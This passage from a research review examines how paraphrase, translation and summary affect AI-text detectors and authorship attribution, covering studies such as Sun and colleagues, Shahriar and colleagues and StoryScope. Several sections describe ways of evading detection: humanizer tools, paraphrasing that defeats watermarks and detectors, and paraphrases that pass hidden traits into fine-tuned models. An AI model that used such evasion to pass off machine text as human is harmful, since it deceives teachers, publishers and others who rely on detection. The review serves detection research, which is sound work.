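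That explanation is probably right, since a test based only on function words (words like "the" and "of", which carry little content) did much worse on the rewritten news articles. The style had changed there too, so something other than style was keeping LUAR's accuracy up. The explanation fits less well with another result, in which LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5% when the researchers shuffled the words of a text, even though shuffling keeps all the topic words. LUAR may simply handle shuffled text badly because it was trained on normal prose, but the drop does suggest that it needs more than a set of topic words.

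Part of the email result also came from trivial content, such as the sender's name at the end of many emails. Without names and quoted messages, LUAR started at 58% and lost 39 points.

More text helps detect a diluted watermark, but it didn't make every author identifiable after rewriting. With eight original posts from each of 20 blog authors, LUAR identified every author. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%, however many posts it had. Pooling posts can't help if an author's rewritten posts all resemble the same wrong person's writing, which probably happened to half of these authors.

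The assistant in the main experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its rewrites may have been cruder than a modern chatbot's. But GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini Flash still caused losses of 52.5 to 60.5 points on blogs and emails. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss. Asking it to correct only grammar and spelling did much less damage.

### Rewriting human text and rewriting machine text

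Many detectors of machine style don't flag everything a model has rewritten, though they should if a paraphrase simply took on the paraphraser's style, regardless of who wrote the original. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested this with 1,800 human texts and four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each human text, they had a model write its own version from scratch, rewrite the human text, and rewrite its own version.

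At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, caught 91.2% of text that models wrote from scratch, 78.3% of text that models wrote and then rewrote, and 30.8% of human text that models rewrote. The figures for Binoculars were 93.5%, 83.0% and 15.1%. Models produced the wording in all three cases, but both detectors missed most of the text whose content came from a person.

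One reason may be that token probabilities depend on content as well as wording. The human review of Trattoria Lucia mentions that the rabbit had run out by eight. A model could rewrite that as "the rabbit was unavailable after eight o'clock", which sounds machine-written, but "rabbit" would still be an unlikely word at that point in a restaurant review. A detector that measures predictability would score the sentence as more human because of its content. If so, the gap in *ARB* is evidence that signs in the content survive a rewrite, and it appears in detectors that people usually think measure only wording.

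Another possible explanation for much of the 78% and 83% is that a model rewriting its own text may leave most of it unchanged. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human text when they rewrite it. RAIDAR, a detector that Perrone and Romano mention, uses this tendency by having a model rewrite a text and measuring how much it changed. Perrone and Romano link the gap to both the source of the text and the amount of change, and they don't claim to have separated the two. Repeating their test with a different model doing the rewriting would help.

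*PADBen* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for eleven detectors, which handled AI paraphrases of machine text but failed on AI paraphrases of human text. Its tests use single sentences or pairs of sentences, which give a detector little text to analyze. Three detectors that rely on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.79 across its five tasks, so the detectors' success on paraphrased machine text was only relative.

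*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu) also concludes that repeated paraphrasing shifts the meaning of a text while preserving "generation patterns", which seems to contradict this report's claim. Its evidence is that texts moved further in a map of meanings than in the paraphrasing model's internal states, which it treats as a record of surface patterns. But the two distances aren't directly comparable, and a model's internal states also represent meaning. The conclusion is easier to accept for machine text, because a model's paraphrase of machine text still reads like a model's work.

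On the same map of meanings, an AI paraphrase of a human text was at a distance of 0.068 from the original, while a text that a model wrote to be equivalent in meaning was at 0.195. After ten rounds of paraphrasing with another model, human texts were at 0.134, so their meaning had drifted but was still close to the original.

### Trained detectors in 2026

Most of the failures above come from detectors that were not trained on paraphrases, or not trained as detectors at all. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of including paraphrases in the training data. Their detector sorts news articles, paper introductions and short stories into four classes, from purely human to fully AI-written, with light and heavy AI rewriting in between. When the detector was trained only on ordinary examples, DIPPER's paraphrases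 made it much less accurate. The two middle classes spread out and overlapped, while fully AI-written texts remained a fairly coherent group. Adding DIPPER's paraphrases to the training data made the detector consistently more robust. Because a detector could do well just by learning patterns specific to DIPPER, the researchers also tested it on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which they had kept out of training.

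Commercial detectors use the same approach. The company Pangram trained its detector on text from humanizers, which are tools that disguise machine text as human, and reports that this raised its detection of such text from 73% to 94%. In the same comparison, GPTZero detected 35% of the humanized text and Binoculars 30%, although both detected about 95% of ordinary machine text.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for Pangram's current model. These figures probably come from different test sets, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same texts. The report also states that the model resists evasion better than the previous version did. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new ai text detector makes only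 one mistake* (2026), the model caught 98.83% of text from 13 humanizers in the company's own tests.

Independent tests support the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which researchers expected almost no machine text. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, compared with about one expected from the company's rate. It caught only 70.8% of machine text in languages other than English. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the slightly later Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones. It missed about ten times as many as the company's rate for Pangram 4 would suggest.

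None of these independent figures measures resistance to paraphrase. Rajendhran and colleagues' test with paraphrased outlines provides the best outside evidence on that. When Pangram 4 labeled human documents in that test as AI, it was correct for a detector of prose, because a model had written the sentences. Models also change, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) treats this problem as a continual shift in the text that detectors have to judge. A detector that can recognize the style of current paraphrasers may therefore miss text from later ones.

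The old and new results are consistent if paraphrasing replaces one style with another. Watermark detectors and classifiers for a single author rely on the original style, so they lose most of their evidence. A detector trained on prose from many models can recognize the new style if a model did the paraphrasing. If a person rewrites the text, the new style is human and gives the detector no evidence of machine writing.

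For the same reason, a positive result from a detector of machine prose doesn't show whether a machine also supplied the content. Suppose one student has a chatbot polish an essay she planned and drafted herself, and another has a chatbot write the whole essay and a second model paraphrase it. A good detector may correctly flag the prose of both essays. To tell the two students apart, someone would have to look at what the essays say.

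## Telling sources apart after paraphrase, translation and summary

To study what texts say separately from how they say it, researchers can have one model rewrite all of them so that they share its style, then train a new classifier on the rewrites. Any differences that still separate the groups of texts must come from the originals.

Two teams tested in 2025 whether classifiers can still identify a text's source after paraphrasing, and their results seem to conflict. In Sun and colleagues' test of five chatbots, a classifier still named the right chatbot more than nine times out of ten after the text was paraphrased. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, found that after five rewrites their best classifiers were only moderately better than guessing at telling human research ideas from machine-generated ones.

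### Naming the chatbot after one rewrite

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. They built the classifier on LLM2vec, a language model adapted to represent whole texts as numbers, and used only the first 512 tokens of each response.

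They then had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of one of the five, paraphrase the responses, translate them into Chinese or summarize them in one paragraph, and they trained a fresh classifier on each version. They ran the same tests on four base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training as assistants. The classifiers named the right model this often, in percent:

| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four base models |
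|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 44.7 |
| Shuffled words only | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Layout only | 73.1 | 38.5 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 25.0 |

The researchers altered the text for two rows without having a model rewrite it. For "shuffled words", they removed punctuation and formatting and put the words in random order. For "layout", they kept marks such as bold type, headers and bullet points and replaced all the text with a placeholder.

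The paraphrase result looks much better than the one in *A Ship of Theseus*, where paraphrasing by ChatGPT more than halved a BERT classifier's score. That classifier had learned from unparaphrased text, so it relied on habits that the paraphraser had removed. A classifier trained on paraphrases can learn which habits remain. Paraphrasing still nearly quadrupled the share of wrong answers here, from 2.2% to 8.6%, measured against the 97.8% baseline that Sun and colleagues give for the rewriting tests.

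### How much of the signal is meaning

Sun and colleagues conclude that a text's meaning matters more than its exact wording for identifying the model that wrote it. The translation result partly supports this, since a Chinese text contains almost none of the original English phrasing, but GPT-4o mini's rewrites kept more than the meaning.

In one example, a user asks how to cope with loneliness and ChatGPT gives eleven numbered suggestions with bold headings. The paraphrase has the same suggestions in the same order, again with numbers and bold headings. It also keeps whole strings of words, such as "reading, painting, cooking, or playing a musical instrument".

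The words, order and layout that survive paraphrasing could help a classifier a lot. A classifier can identify the chatbot 88.9% of the time from shuffled words alone and 73.1% of the time from layout alone. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so the evidence overlaps, and a classifier that loses one kind can fall back on another. The 91.4% accuracy after paraphrase shows that a classifier doesn't need the exact original wording, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining evidence is meaning and how much is surviving words, order and layout.

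Shuffled words don't measure style alone either, because a shuffled answer about loneliness still contains "volunteer", "therapist" and "pet", which reveal much of its content. When Sun and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the frequency of words and word pairs, it reached 85.5%. The most useful phrases were mostly transitions and emphasis, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Some of these habits could survive a paraphrase. If "According to the text" becomes "The text states that", the answer still opens by referring to its source.

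The base models provide a partial check on the role of layout because they mostly write plain text. Layout alone identifies the source 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 15.6 points for the base models and by about 6 for the chat models. We would expect this difference if surviving layout raises the chat models' score, though base models are also harder to tell apart in the first place. Accuracy for the base models after paraphrasing was still 71.7%, far above chance, with little help from layout.

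The summaries are better evidence about meaning, despite the lower score. In the loneliness example, the summary is one plain paragraph that includes all eleven suggestions but drops nearly all the examples. Claude's answer to the same question has different suggestions, including keeping a journal, getting enough sleep and eating healthy meals. It also includes joining social media groups, while ChatGPT's answer includes using social media less. A summary can preserve differences like these while losing the layout and most of the wording.

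Another pair of results suggests how much a summary removes of what identifies a model. Sun and colleagues asked four small open models trained as assistants to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and the classifier identified the model correctly 93.0% of the time. When GPT-4o mini summarized the same models' full answers in one paragraph, the classifier was right 57.5% of the time. Both versions are short single paragraphs, so length and layout probably explain little of the 35-point difference. The models that wrote their own short answers chose both the wording and the content, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

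How much of the original style survives a rewrite also depends on the rewriter. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers had chatbots rewrite 300 personal narratives, then tried to match each rewrite to its original using only measured style features. They matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7% of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Guessing would match 0.3%. Sun and colleagues might well have got a figure other than 91.4% with a different paraphraser.

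### Marks that pass from one model to another

Naming the model behind a text is also harder because developers often fine-tune a model (train it further) on text from a stronger one. To test whether the stronger model's habits carry over, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on answers from Gemma 2 9B to the same prompts. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The copies started out identical, so the difference came from the training text.

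When the researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

A student model, trained on a teacher model's output, inherits at least some of the teacher's grammatical patterns. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the output of five larger models, then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measuring the overall similarity between student and teacher texts worked about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.49 to 0.53). A classifier that used common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. These figures come from the paper's table, though its text gives slightly lower ones.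 A classifier that used short sequences of words was right 44% to 68% of the time, so grammar had only a small advantage.

These habits can survive much later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, studied twelve public models descended from two small Qwen models that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1. Ten had been trained further by reward or self-play, with no new text from R1. Using only sequences of parts of speech, the researchers identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve from among ten candidates. They correctly found no sign of R1 in the two Qwen models from before the R1 training. They caution that a teacher may have been used even if a test finds no sign of it, because later fine-tuning on other text can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify.

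Sequences of parts of speech are surface signals, so a paraphrase would probably disrupt them, though Jang and colleagues leave the effect of rewriting for future work. A paraphraser can also pass on traits of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on faithful paraphrases by a version of the same model that had been given a trait, such as a preference for dolphins or eagles. The fine-tuned model picked up two of the five traits strongly, although the researchers couldn't fully rule out slight differences in meaning between these paraphrases and neutral ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B.

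If many chatbots are trained on the output of the same few models, it will be harder to tell which chatbot wrote a text, but not necessarily harder to tell that a chatbot wrote it. When Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on responses from Grok, which they had left out of its training data, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. The classifier could only choose among the sources it was trained on, so this shows a resemblance but doesn't establish that Grok learned from ChatGPT. It does suggest that chatbots share habits, which are what matter for telling machine-written text from human writing.

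### Five rewrites of a research idea

Shahriar and colleagues did compare machines with people, using 846 papers from five computer science conferences between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper, with instructions to leave out the solution. A model then proposed its own solution. They split the work among six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each problem, the same model rewrote both the human idea and the machine idea.

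The first stage was a three-paragraph summary of each idea. In each of the next four stages, a model rewrote the previous version in one of four ways: in general terms, for a lay audience, very briefly, or in technical detail. It never used the same way twice in a row. The researchers trained classifiers on each stage and kept every version of an idea on the same side of the split between training and test data. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, where guessing gives 50:

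| Classifier | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 92.3 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
| T5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.9 |
| T5, trained on all stages | 89.7 | 81.0 | 72.1 | 67.1 | 64.0 |

BigBird had an advantage because its input included the research problem along with the idea. Adding the problem also improved four other classifiers, by 0.7 to 3.0 points on average.

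Much of the evidence in the early stages came from single words. A simple word-based classifier scored 77 at the first stage, and words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" were signs of a machine source. Shahriar and colleagues treat these words as surface features, but they may also reflect the content of what models propose. If a model tends to propose an adaptive hybrid system for any research problem, a faithful paraphrase would have to keep that proposal.

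Rewriting for a lay audience lowered scores the most, but only to about 3% below the overall average of 64.5. An example in the paper, about the shortage of realistic data for training programs that write code, shows how this can happen. The human researchers took pieces of code from competitive programming sites and paired them with their tests. The model proposed collecting C++ projects from GitHub and Bitbucket and having experts and crowdworkers check the tasks. The lay version of the model's idea leaves out the websites, experts and crowdworkers, and describes only a large, varied collection of real-world C++ tasks. The lay version of the human idea still mentions the competition sites and the tests, but otherwise it also describes a large new collection of real-world tasks.

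The prompts told the rewriting models not to add or remove anything. But three of the four also asked for "only the main idea", which in effect told the models to drop details. The fourth asked for a detailed technical breakdown, and in the example, the technical version of the human idea added a claim to cover "multiple programming paradigms", which wasn't in the summary it came from. So repeated rewriting replaced some of the human content with machine content. Many of these rewrites are closer to summaries than to paraphrases, and the scores fell partly because the rewrites lost content.

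### Why the two results are compatible

The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because their chance levels differ. A rough correction is to measure how far a classifier gets from guessing towards a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

On this scale, the classifier in the chatbot study scores 0.89 after a paraphrase, and the best classifier of research ideas scores 0.85 after the first-stage summary, so the results are nearly the same after a single rewrite that leaves room for detail. The chatbot classifier drops to 0.48 on one-paragraph summaries, which is between the scores for research ideas at the second stage (0.67) and the third (0.42). The score for research ideas falls to 0.26 by the fifth stage.

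Compression seems to explain a lot of this, since one severe summary hurts classification about as much as two or three stages of rewriting. The number of passes also matters, as the best classifier's lead over guessing shrank by an average of about a quarter per stage, roughly the compounding loss that the shrinking-gap calculation predicts. Sun and colleagues tested only one pass, so we can't infer from their 91.4% how accurate classification would be after five.

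The content may also have differed less to begin with. Both teams gave every source the same question, but a question about loneliness allows dozens of suggestions, while almost any solution to a lack of real-world data will be a new dataset. However, the human papers describe finished work and the machine-written texts describe plans. In the example, the human summary names its dataset, while the machine summary includes sentences about what "we plan" to do. This difference would make the first stage easier than a pure test of ideas, and it could easily disappear in later rewrites.

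The groups in the study of ideas were also harder for a classifier to learn. In the chatbot study, each group is the output of one model with its own consistent habits. The study of ideas mixes six models in the machine group and papers by many research teams in the human group, so a classifier has to find something that the six models share and the researchers mostly lack.

Sun and colleagues trained on 50,000 different responses and found that accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 training examples. Shahriar and colleagues also had far fewer examples, with 1,692 texts at the first stage and 6,768 at each later one, before setting any aside for testing. The later texts were four versions of each idea, so no classifier was trained on more than 846 human ideas. The small number of ideas may have held all the scores down, but it can't explain why they fell from stage to stage, because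 the later classifiers had four times as many texts as the first-stage ones and still did worse.

### What a weak classifier can't show

If a classifier reliably beats guessing on new texts, the groups must differ in some way, but failure doesn't show that they are the same, because the classifier may have missed a difference. Its accuracy therefore sets a lower limit on the total variation distance between the groups, but no upper limit. If two sources are equally common and a classifier is right 63% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.26 and could be much larger.

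A classifier can fail to identify the source of a rewritten text even when signs of that source remain. T5 scored 49.9 on fifth-stage texts, no better than chance, when trained only on that stage, but 64.0 when trained on all five. The first test alone might have led someone to conclude that five rewrites erase the origin of an idea. T5 probably needed the earlier versions, where the signs were stronger, to learn to detect them. T5 is an extreme case, since training on all stages raised fifth-stage scores by only 2.4 points on average across the twelve setups, and T5 accounts for nearly half of that gain.

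The choice of classifier matters most when the signs are faint. When Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on unrewritten text from chat models, BERT scored 91.1% and LLM2vec 97.1%. On text from base models, which are harder to tell apart, BERT scored 66.0% and LLM2vec 87.3%. Shahriar and colleagues relied on BERT and other fairly small models. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a far larger classifier on about a million paraphrased outlines, and it does separate human from machine ideas, though the outlines had kept much more detail than a fifth-stage rewrite does.

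Showing that a signal is gone would require several strong classifiers whose scores stop improving with more data. The fifth-stage results are partial evidence. When trained on all stages, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and BigBird all score between 61 and 65, which suggests that the signal is weak rather than that each model is failing for a different reason. But they were all trained on the same 846 problems, so more papers might improve all their scores.

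Shahriar and colleagues also used two measures of the distance between human and machine ideas that don't need a classifier, and the distance fell at every stage. The first measure compares the words of the texts, so it could fall because the same model kept rewriting both sides, even if the ideas stayed as different as before. The second compares the average embedding (a numerical representation of meaning) of the human ideas with that of the machine ideas, relative to the spread within each group. This is closer to a measure of content, but it misses differences that don't change the averages, such as human ideas being more varied than machine ones.

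## Telling stories apart by plot and structure alone

When a model rewrites a text, some of the original wording may remain. Russell and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of fiction with a system called StoryScope. It answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about each story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme, and gives the classifier only the answers. The stories average nearly 5,000 words, so they also contain far more content than the short research ideas that Shahriar and colleagues rewrote.

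### From a story to a list of answers

Russell and colleagues took 10,272 human short stories from anthologies in Books3, a large collection of digitized books. For each one, a model wrote a prompt of at most 120 words that gave the situation, a key character or setting, and the theme. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from that prompt. The human authors never saw the prompts, which were based on their finished stories.

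A model also came up with the questions. The researchers set aside 100 prompts, each with six stories, and GPT-5.1 filled in a form about each story's characters, events, causes, setting and order of telling. It then compared the forms and proposed questions whose answers seemed to differ between sources. Using forms steered it towards structure. In an early trial, it compared the stories themselves and proposed more questions about vocabulary and imagery. Only six of the 20 most useful features from that trial were the same as those found using forms.

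Merging near-duplicates left 304 questions, 257 of which don't depend on style. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions using the full text of every story. Two people checked 240 of its answers across 12 stories by answering the same questions. One agreed with Gemini 92% of the time and the other 80%, while the two agreed with each other 77% of the time. Gemini's answers therefore seem about as reliable as a human reader's, though 12 stories is a small sample.

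The classifier combines several hundred small decision trees. These are its macro-F1 scores on stories from prompts it hadn't seen in training, along with the score of ModernBERT, a language model that the researchers trained on the prose itself:

| Input | Human or machine | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| 39 style features | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| All 304 features | 96.0 | 77.3 |
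| 30 core narrative features | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| Prose (ModernBERT) | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The core features are those that separated people from all five models most consistently.

The narrative features did better than the style features, but there were over six times as many narrative features, and the style features were a model's answers to broad questions about the prose. When the researchers instead counted 144 surface features, such as sentence lengths, punctuation and function words, a classifier of the same type scored 99.8. Style is still the stronger signal in a story that nobody has edited, and the narrative score shows how much evidence is left when style is ignored.

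A macro-F1 of 93.2 also hides an imbalance in the errors. The paper's scores for each class imply that the classifier labelled about 11% of human stories as machine-written and missed about 2% of machine stories. A publisher could choose a stricter threshold to wrongly accuse fewer human authors.

Russell and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the result. Human stories tend to be longer, but the score stayed at 93.2 on a sample where human and machine stories had similar lengths. The score ranged from 90.0 for mysteries to 96.2 for historical fiction, so no single genre accounts for the result. The score also barely changed when they removed prompts based on famous stories that a model had probably memorized.

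The result also doesn't depend much on whether borderline features, such as emotions conveyed through the body, count as content. The score falls only to 92.0 without the questions about characters, which include the one about emotions, and to 92.8 without the questions about setting, which cover sensory description.

When the classifier had to name the source, most of its errors confused one model with another, especially Gemini with DeepSeek. Some models do have habits of their own. GPT-5.4 used gossip as a plot device in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources, and events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any other source's. But the models' stories resemble each other more than they resemble human ones, which helps explain why it is easier to recognize a machine story than to tell which model wrote it. The human story had the most unusual combination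 of features of the six stories for 57.8% of the prompts, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

### What people and models do differently

These are some of the largest differences, as percentages of stories:

| Feature | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77 | 52 |
| There are no subplots | 79 | 57 |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69 | 46 |
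| Characters debate philosophical questions | 59 | 34 |
| The story refers to specific works or authors by name | 24 | 47 |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38 | 59 |

A faithful paraphrase would leave most of these features in place. If a story ends with "She understood at last that grief was only love with nowhere to go", a paraphraser might write "It finally came to her that grieving was a way of loving someone who had left", which still explains the theme. If a character is reading *Middlemarch*, a paraphraser would probably keep the book. It also can't add a subplot without writing new events.

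Human stories also jump around in time more than machine stories. Russell and colleagues give the example that a person might begin a mystery at the funeral and trace it back through decades, while a model would start with the first clue and end with the solution. On a scale from 1 to 5 for jumps in time, human stories average 2.40 and machine stories 2.12. This difference is small, so a flashback in one story is little evidence that a person wrote it.

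One difference in the paper looks larger than the data can support. The paper states in its text that 67% of human stories and 39% of machine stories break the fourth wall by drawing attention to themselves as stories. In its table of features, these figures are averages of 0.67 and 0.39 on a scale that starts at 0, so they aren't percentages of stories.

The prompts may explain part of the difference in how often narrators comment on the theme. The model that wrote the prompts was told to convey each story's theme, and one example asks the writer to explore how a forensic case challenges a scientist's "academic detachment". A model given this prompt may well state the theme in the story, while the human author had no such instruction. The prompts' length may matter too, because a summary of at most 120 words will usually leave out the original's subplots, and a model that follows it closely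 won't put them back. People who use chatbots to write stories also give them short prompts, so the differences may still help with detection. But the differences may come partly from working from a summary, and a longer, more detailed prompt could reduce them.

### How much three signs are worth together

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature points to one origin rather than another. It is the share of machine stories that have the feature divided by the share of human stories that have it. For a narrator who comments on the theme, this is 77/52, or about 1.5. If features are independent within each group, we can multiply their ratios. For a story with a narrator who comments on the theme, no subplots and a resolution that comes from the protagonist's choices, this gives:

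$$\frac{77}{52} \times \frac{79}{57} \times \frac{69}{46} \approx 1.48 \times 1.39 \times 1.50 \approx 3.1$$

If human and machine stories were equally common, the probability that a machine wrote this one would be about 75%. If only one story in ten were machine-written, that probability would be about 25%.

A story with none of the three features gives stronger evidence in the other direction. On the same assumption, about 11% of human stories and 1.5% of machine stories would lack all three, a ratio of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of a human author.

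The ratio of 3.1 is probably too high, because the features are unlikely to be independent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CraftAlign* that an explicit theme, a linear plot and a complete ending may suit a children's fable. A person writing a fable is therefore likely to produce several of these features at once, so after seeing one, we learn less from the others. In the extreme case, every story resolved by the protagonist's choices would also have no subplots and a narrator who comments on the theme. Then 69% of machine stories and 46% of human stories would have all three features, and the ratio would be 1.5, the same as for the protagonist's choices alone.

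If the features overlap to a similar degree in human and machine stories, the real ratio is between 1.5 and 3.1. Overlap only among machine stories could push it above 3.1, but the fable suggests that human stories have the same overlap. Russell and colleagues also sorted the narrative questions into nine groups, such as plot, setting and time, and found that removing any one group lowered the score by at most 1.2 points, which suggests that much of their evidence is redundant. Finding the actual ratio would require counting how many stories of each kind have all three features. The classifier doesn't multiply ratios this way, since decision trees can learn which features tend to occur together.

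### Editing the prose and leaving the plot

Russell and colleagues edited 278 stories by Gemini to test whether the narrative features survive a change of style. They used a method from other researchers that finds and rewrites passages with any of seven common faults of machine prose, including clichés, redundant exposition and purple prose. Gemini rewrote the passages, guided by 25 examples from professional writers. The classifier's macro-F1 fell from 95.5% on the original stories to 93.9% on the edited ones.

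This shows that the classifier wasn't relying on clichés or purple prose, but it's a mild test. The edits were local, so they may have left most of the prose unchanged, and they weren't meant to change the plot. Some of the small drop may come from changes to the content, since cutting redundant exposition can remove a narrator's explanation of the theme. The researchers ran only the narrative classifier on the edited stories, so we don't know whether a style-based detector would have done any worse. Gemini wrote the stories, edited them and answered the questions about them, and another editor might have made different changes.

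A test by Yang and colleagues comes closer to a full paraphrase. They took 50 machine stories, ten from each of StoryScope's five models, and had three other models rewrite each one in full to read more like polished human fiction. They told the models not to change the plot, theme, order of scenes or ending. They then estimated the 304 StoryScope features for each new version and used them to score whether it looked more human or more machine-like. Only 45% of the rewrites moved towards the human side, and 19% ended up there. On average, the stories moved slightly further from the human side.

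That is what we would expect if most of the evidence is in the plot. But the score includes the 39 style features, so the rewrites may also have failed to make the prose more human. The instructions also suggested working on sensory detail and characters' inner lives, which machine stories already have more of than human stories do. When the editors also received a few instructions aimed at particular features, such as mixing tenses in a story told entirely in the past, 47% of the rewrites scored as human.

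### Whether the prose affects the answers

StoryScope's classifier doesn't receive the prose, but Gemini reads it to answer the questions. Nobody told Gemini who wrote each story, but recognizing machine-written prose could still have influenced its answers. For example, Gemini might be more likely to judge that a narrator is moralizing if the story sounds like a chatbot wrote it. The classifier would then pick up evidence of style through an answer about content.

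The model Yang and colleagues used to estimate the features gives some reason to take this seriously. They trained it to reproduce Gemini's answers, but its input is limited to the first 512 and last 512 tokens of a story, or roughly 800 words at most, which leaves out most of the plot of a 5,000-word story. Yet a classifier using its estimates of all 304 features reached a macro-F1 of 93%, compared with 95% using Gemini's answers.

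Openings and endings may reveal a lot about a story, because they often establish the setting, resolve the plot and state the theme. The model may also have learned that stories with a certain kind of prose tend to have no subplots, and answered accordingly. If so, answers about plot can carry information from the prose, though this wouldn't prove that Gemini does the same when it has the full text.

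Rajendhran and colleagues ran a stricter test on 50 stories that people wrote from AI-generated plots. Their outline-based detector flagged 68% of the stories as having AI ideas. Since people wrote the prose, at least some of the evidence of machine origin in fiction must lie in the plot.

### Structure as a feature in detectors

Earlier detectors used structure on a smaller scale, often the relations between neighboring parts of a text, which linguists call discourse relations. For example, a sentence may give the cause of what the previous sentence describes, or add detail to it. *Threads of Subtlety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used programs to arrange each text's relations into a tree, then looked for patterns in the trees that distinguish human from machine writing. *Under the Surface* (2024) compared such trees for pairs of human and machine texts and found that some small patterns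 were typical of one or the other. The structure of human texts also varied more clearly with the kind of text than the structure of machine texts did.

Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, found that the events in text by models such as GPT-4, and the transitions between them, differ from those in human writing. The difference remained when the researchers changed the text-generation settings. StoryScope uses questions about causes and time jumps to look for similar differences across a whole story.

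Li, Milling and colleagues (2024), in *Discourse Features Enhance Detection of Document-Level Machine-Generated Content*, tested discourse relations on paraphrased documents. Their detector, DTransformer, splits a document into sentences and labels the relation between each sentence and the one before it. It then combines the labels with a numerical representation of each sentence to decide whether the text is human or machine-written. The researchers tried an older and a newer set of labels. They compared DTransformer with GPTZero, two other commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older language model trained to detect machine text. Accuracy is in percent, and guessing gives 50:

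| Dataset | Source of the machine texts | Best other detector | DTransformer, older labels | DTransformer, newer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraLFQA | Human answers paraphrased by DIPPER | 52 | 67 | 70 |
| paraWP | Human stories that GPT-3.5 summarized and expanded again | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| PlagBench | Human texts paraphrased by GPT | 69 | 69 | 61 |
| M4 (WikiHow) | How-to articles from several models, not close paraphrases | 93 | 95 | 94 |

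The only large gain was on paraLFQA, at 18 points according to the table but 15.5 according to the paper's summary. On PlagBench there was no gain, and the newer labels did eight points worse than the older ones. That dataset has only 135 pairs of texts, a fifth of them used for testing, so the eight points amount to about four texts.

Even the gain on paraLFQA may not come from discourse relations, because Li and colleagues trained DTransformer on examples from each dataset and the commercial detectors had no such training. To isolate the effect of the discourse-relation labels, the researchers also trained a similar model without them on paraWP, and it was right only 53% of the time. But GPTZero reached 95% on the same dataset without the labels, so the similar model probably did badly because it was poorly trained, not because the text lacked other signs of machine writing.

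In the three paraphrase datasets, the machine texts are rewrites of human ones, so DTransformer has to detect marks left by the paraphraser, not signs of machine origin that survived paraphrasing. For paraLFQA, the researchers set DIPPER to its maximum level of reordering. This may put an example before the point it illustrates, or a consequence before its cause, and a detector could learn to recognize such changes. If it did, its success would show that heavy reordering damages a text's structure, and a paraphraser that kept the sentences in order would leave fewer marks to detect.

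The labels also depend partly on wording. In the paper's example, sentences that start with "So" or "But" are labeled as cause, and one that starts with "For example" is labeled as an illustration. A paraphraser can easily drop or replace these words, but removing a subplot or a flashback means changing what happens in the story or the order in which it is told.

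## Separating who had the ideas from who wrote the words

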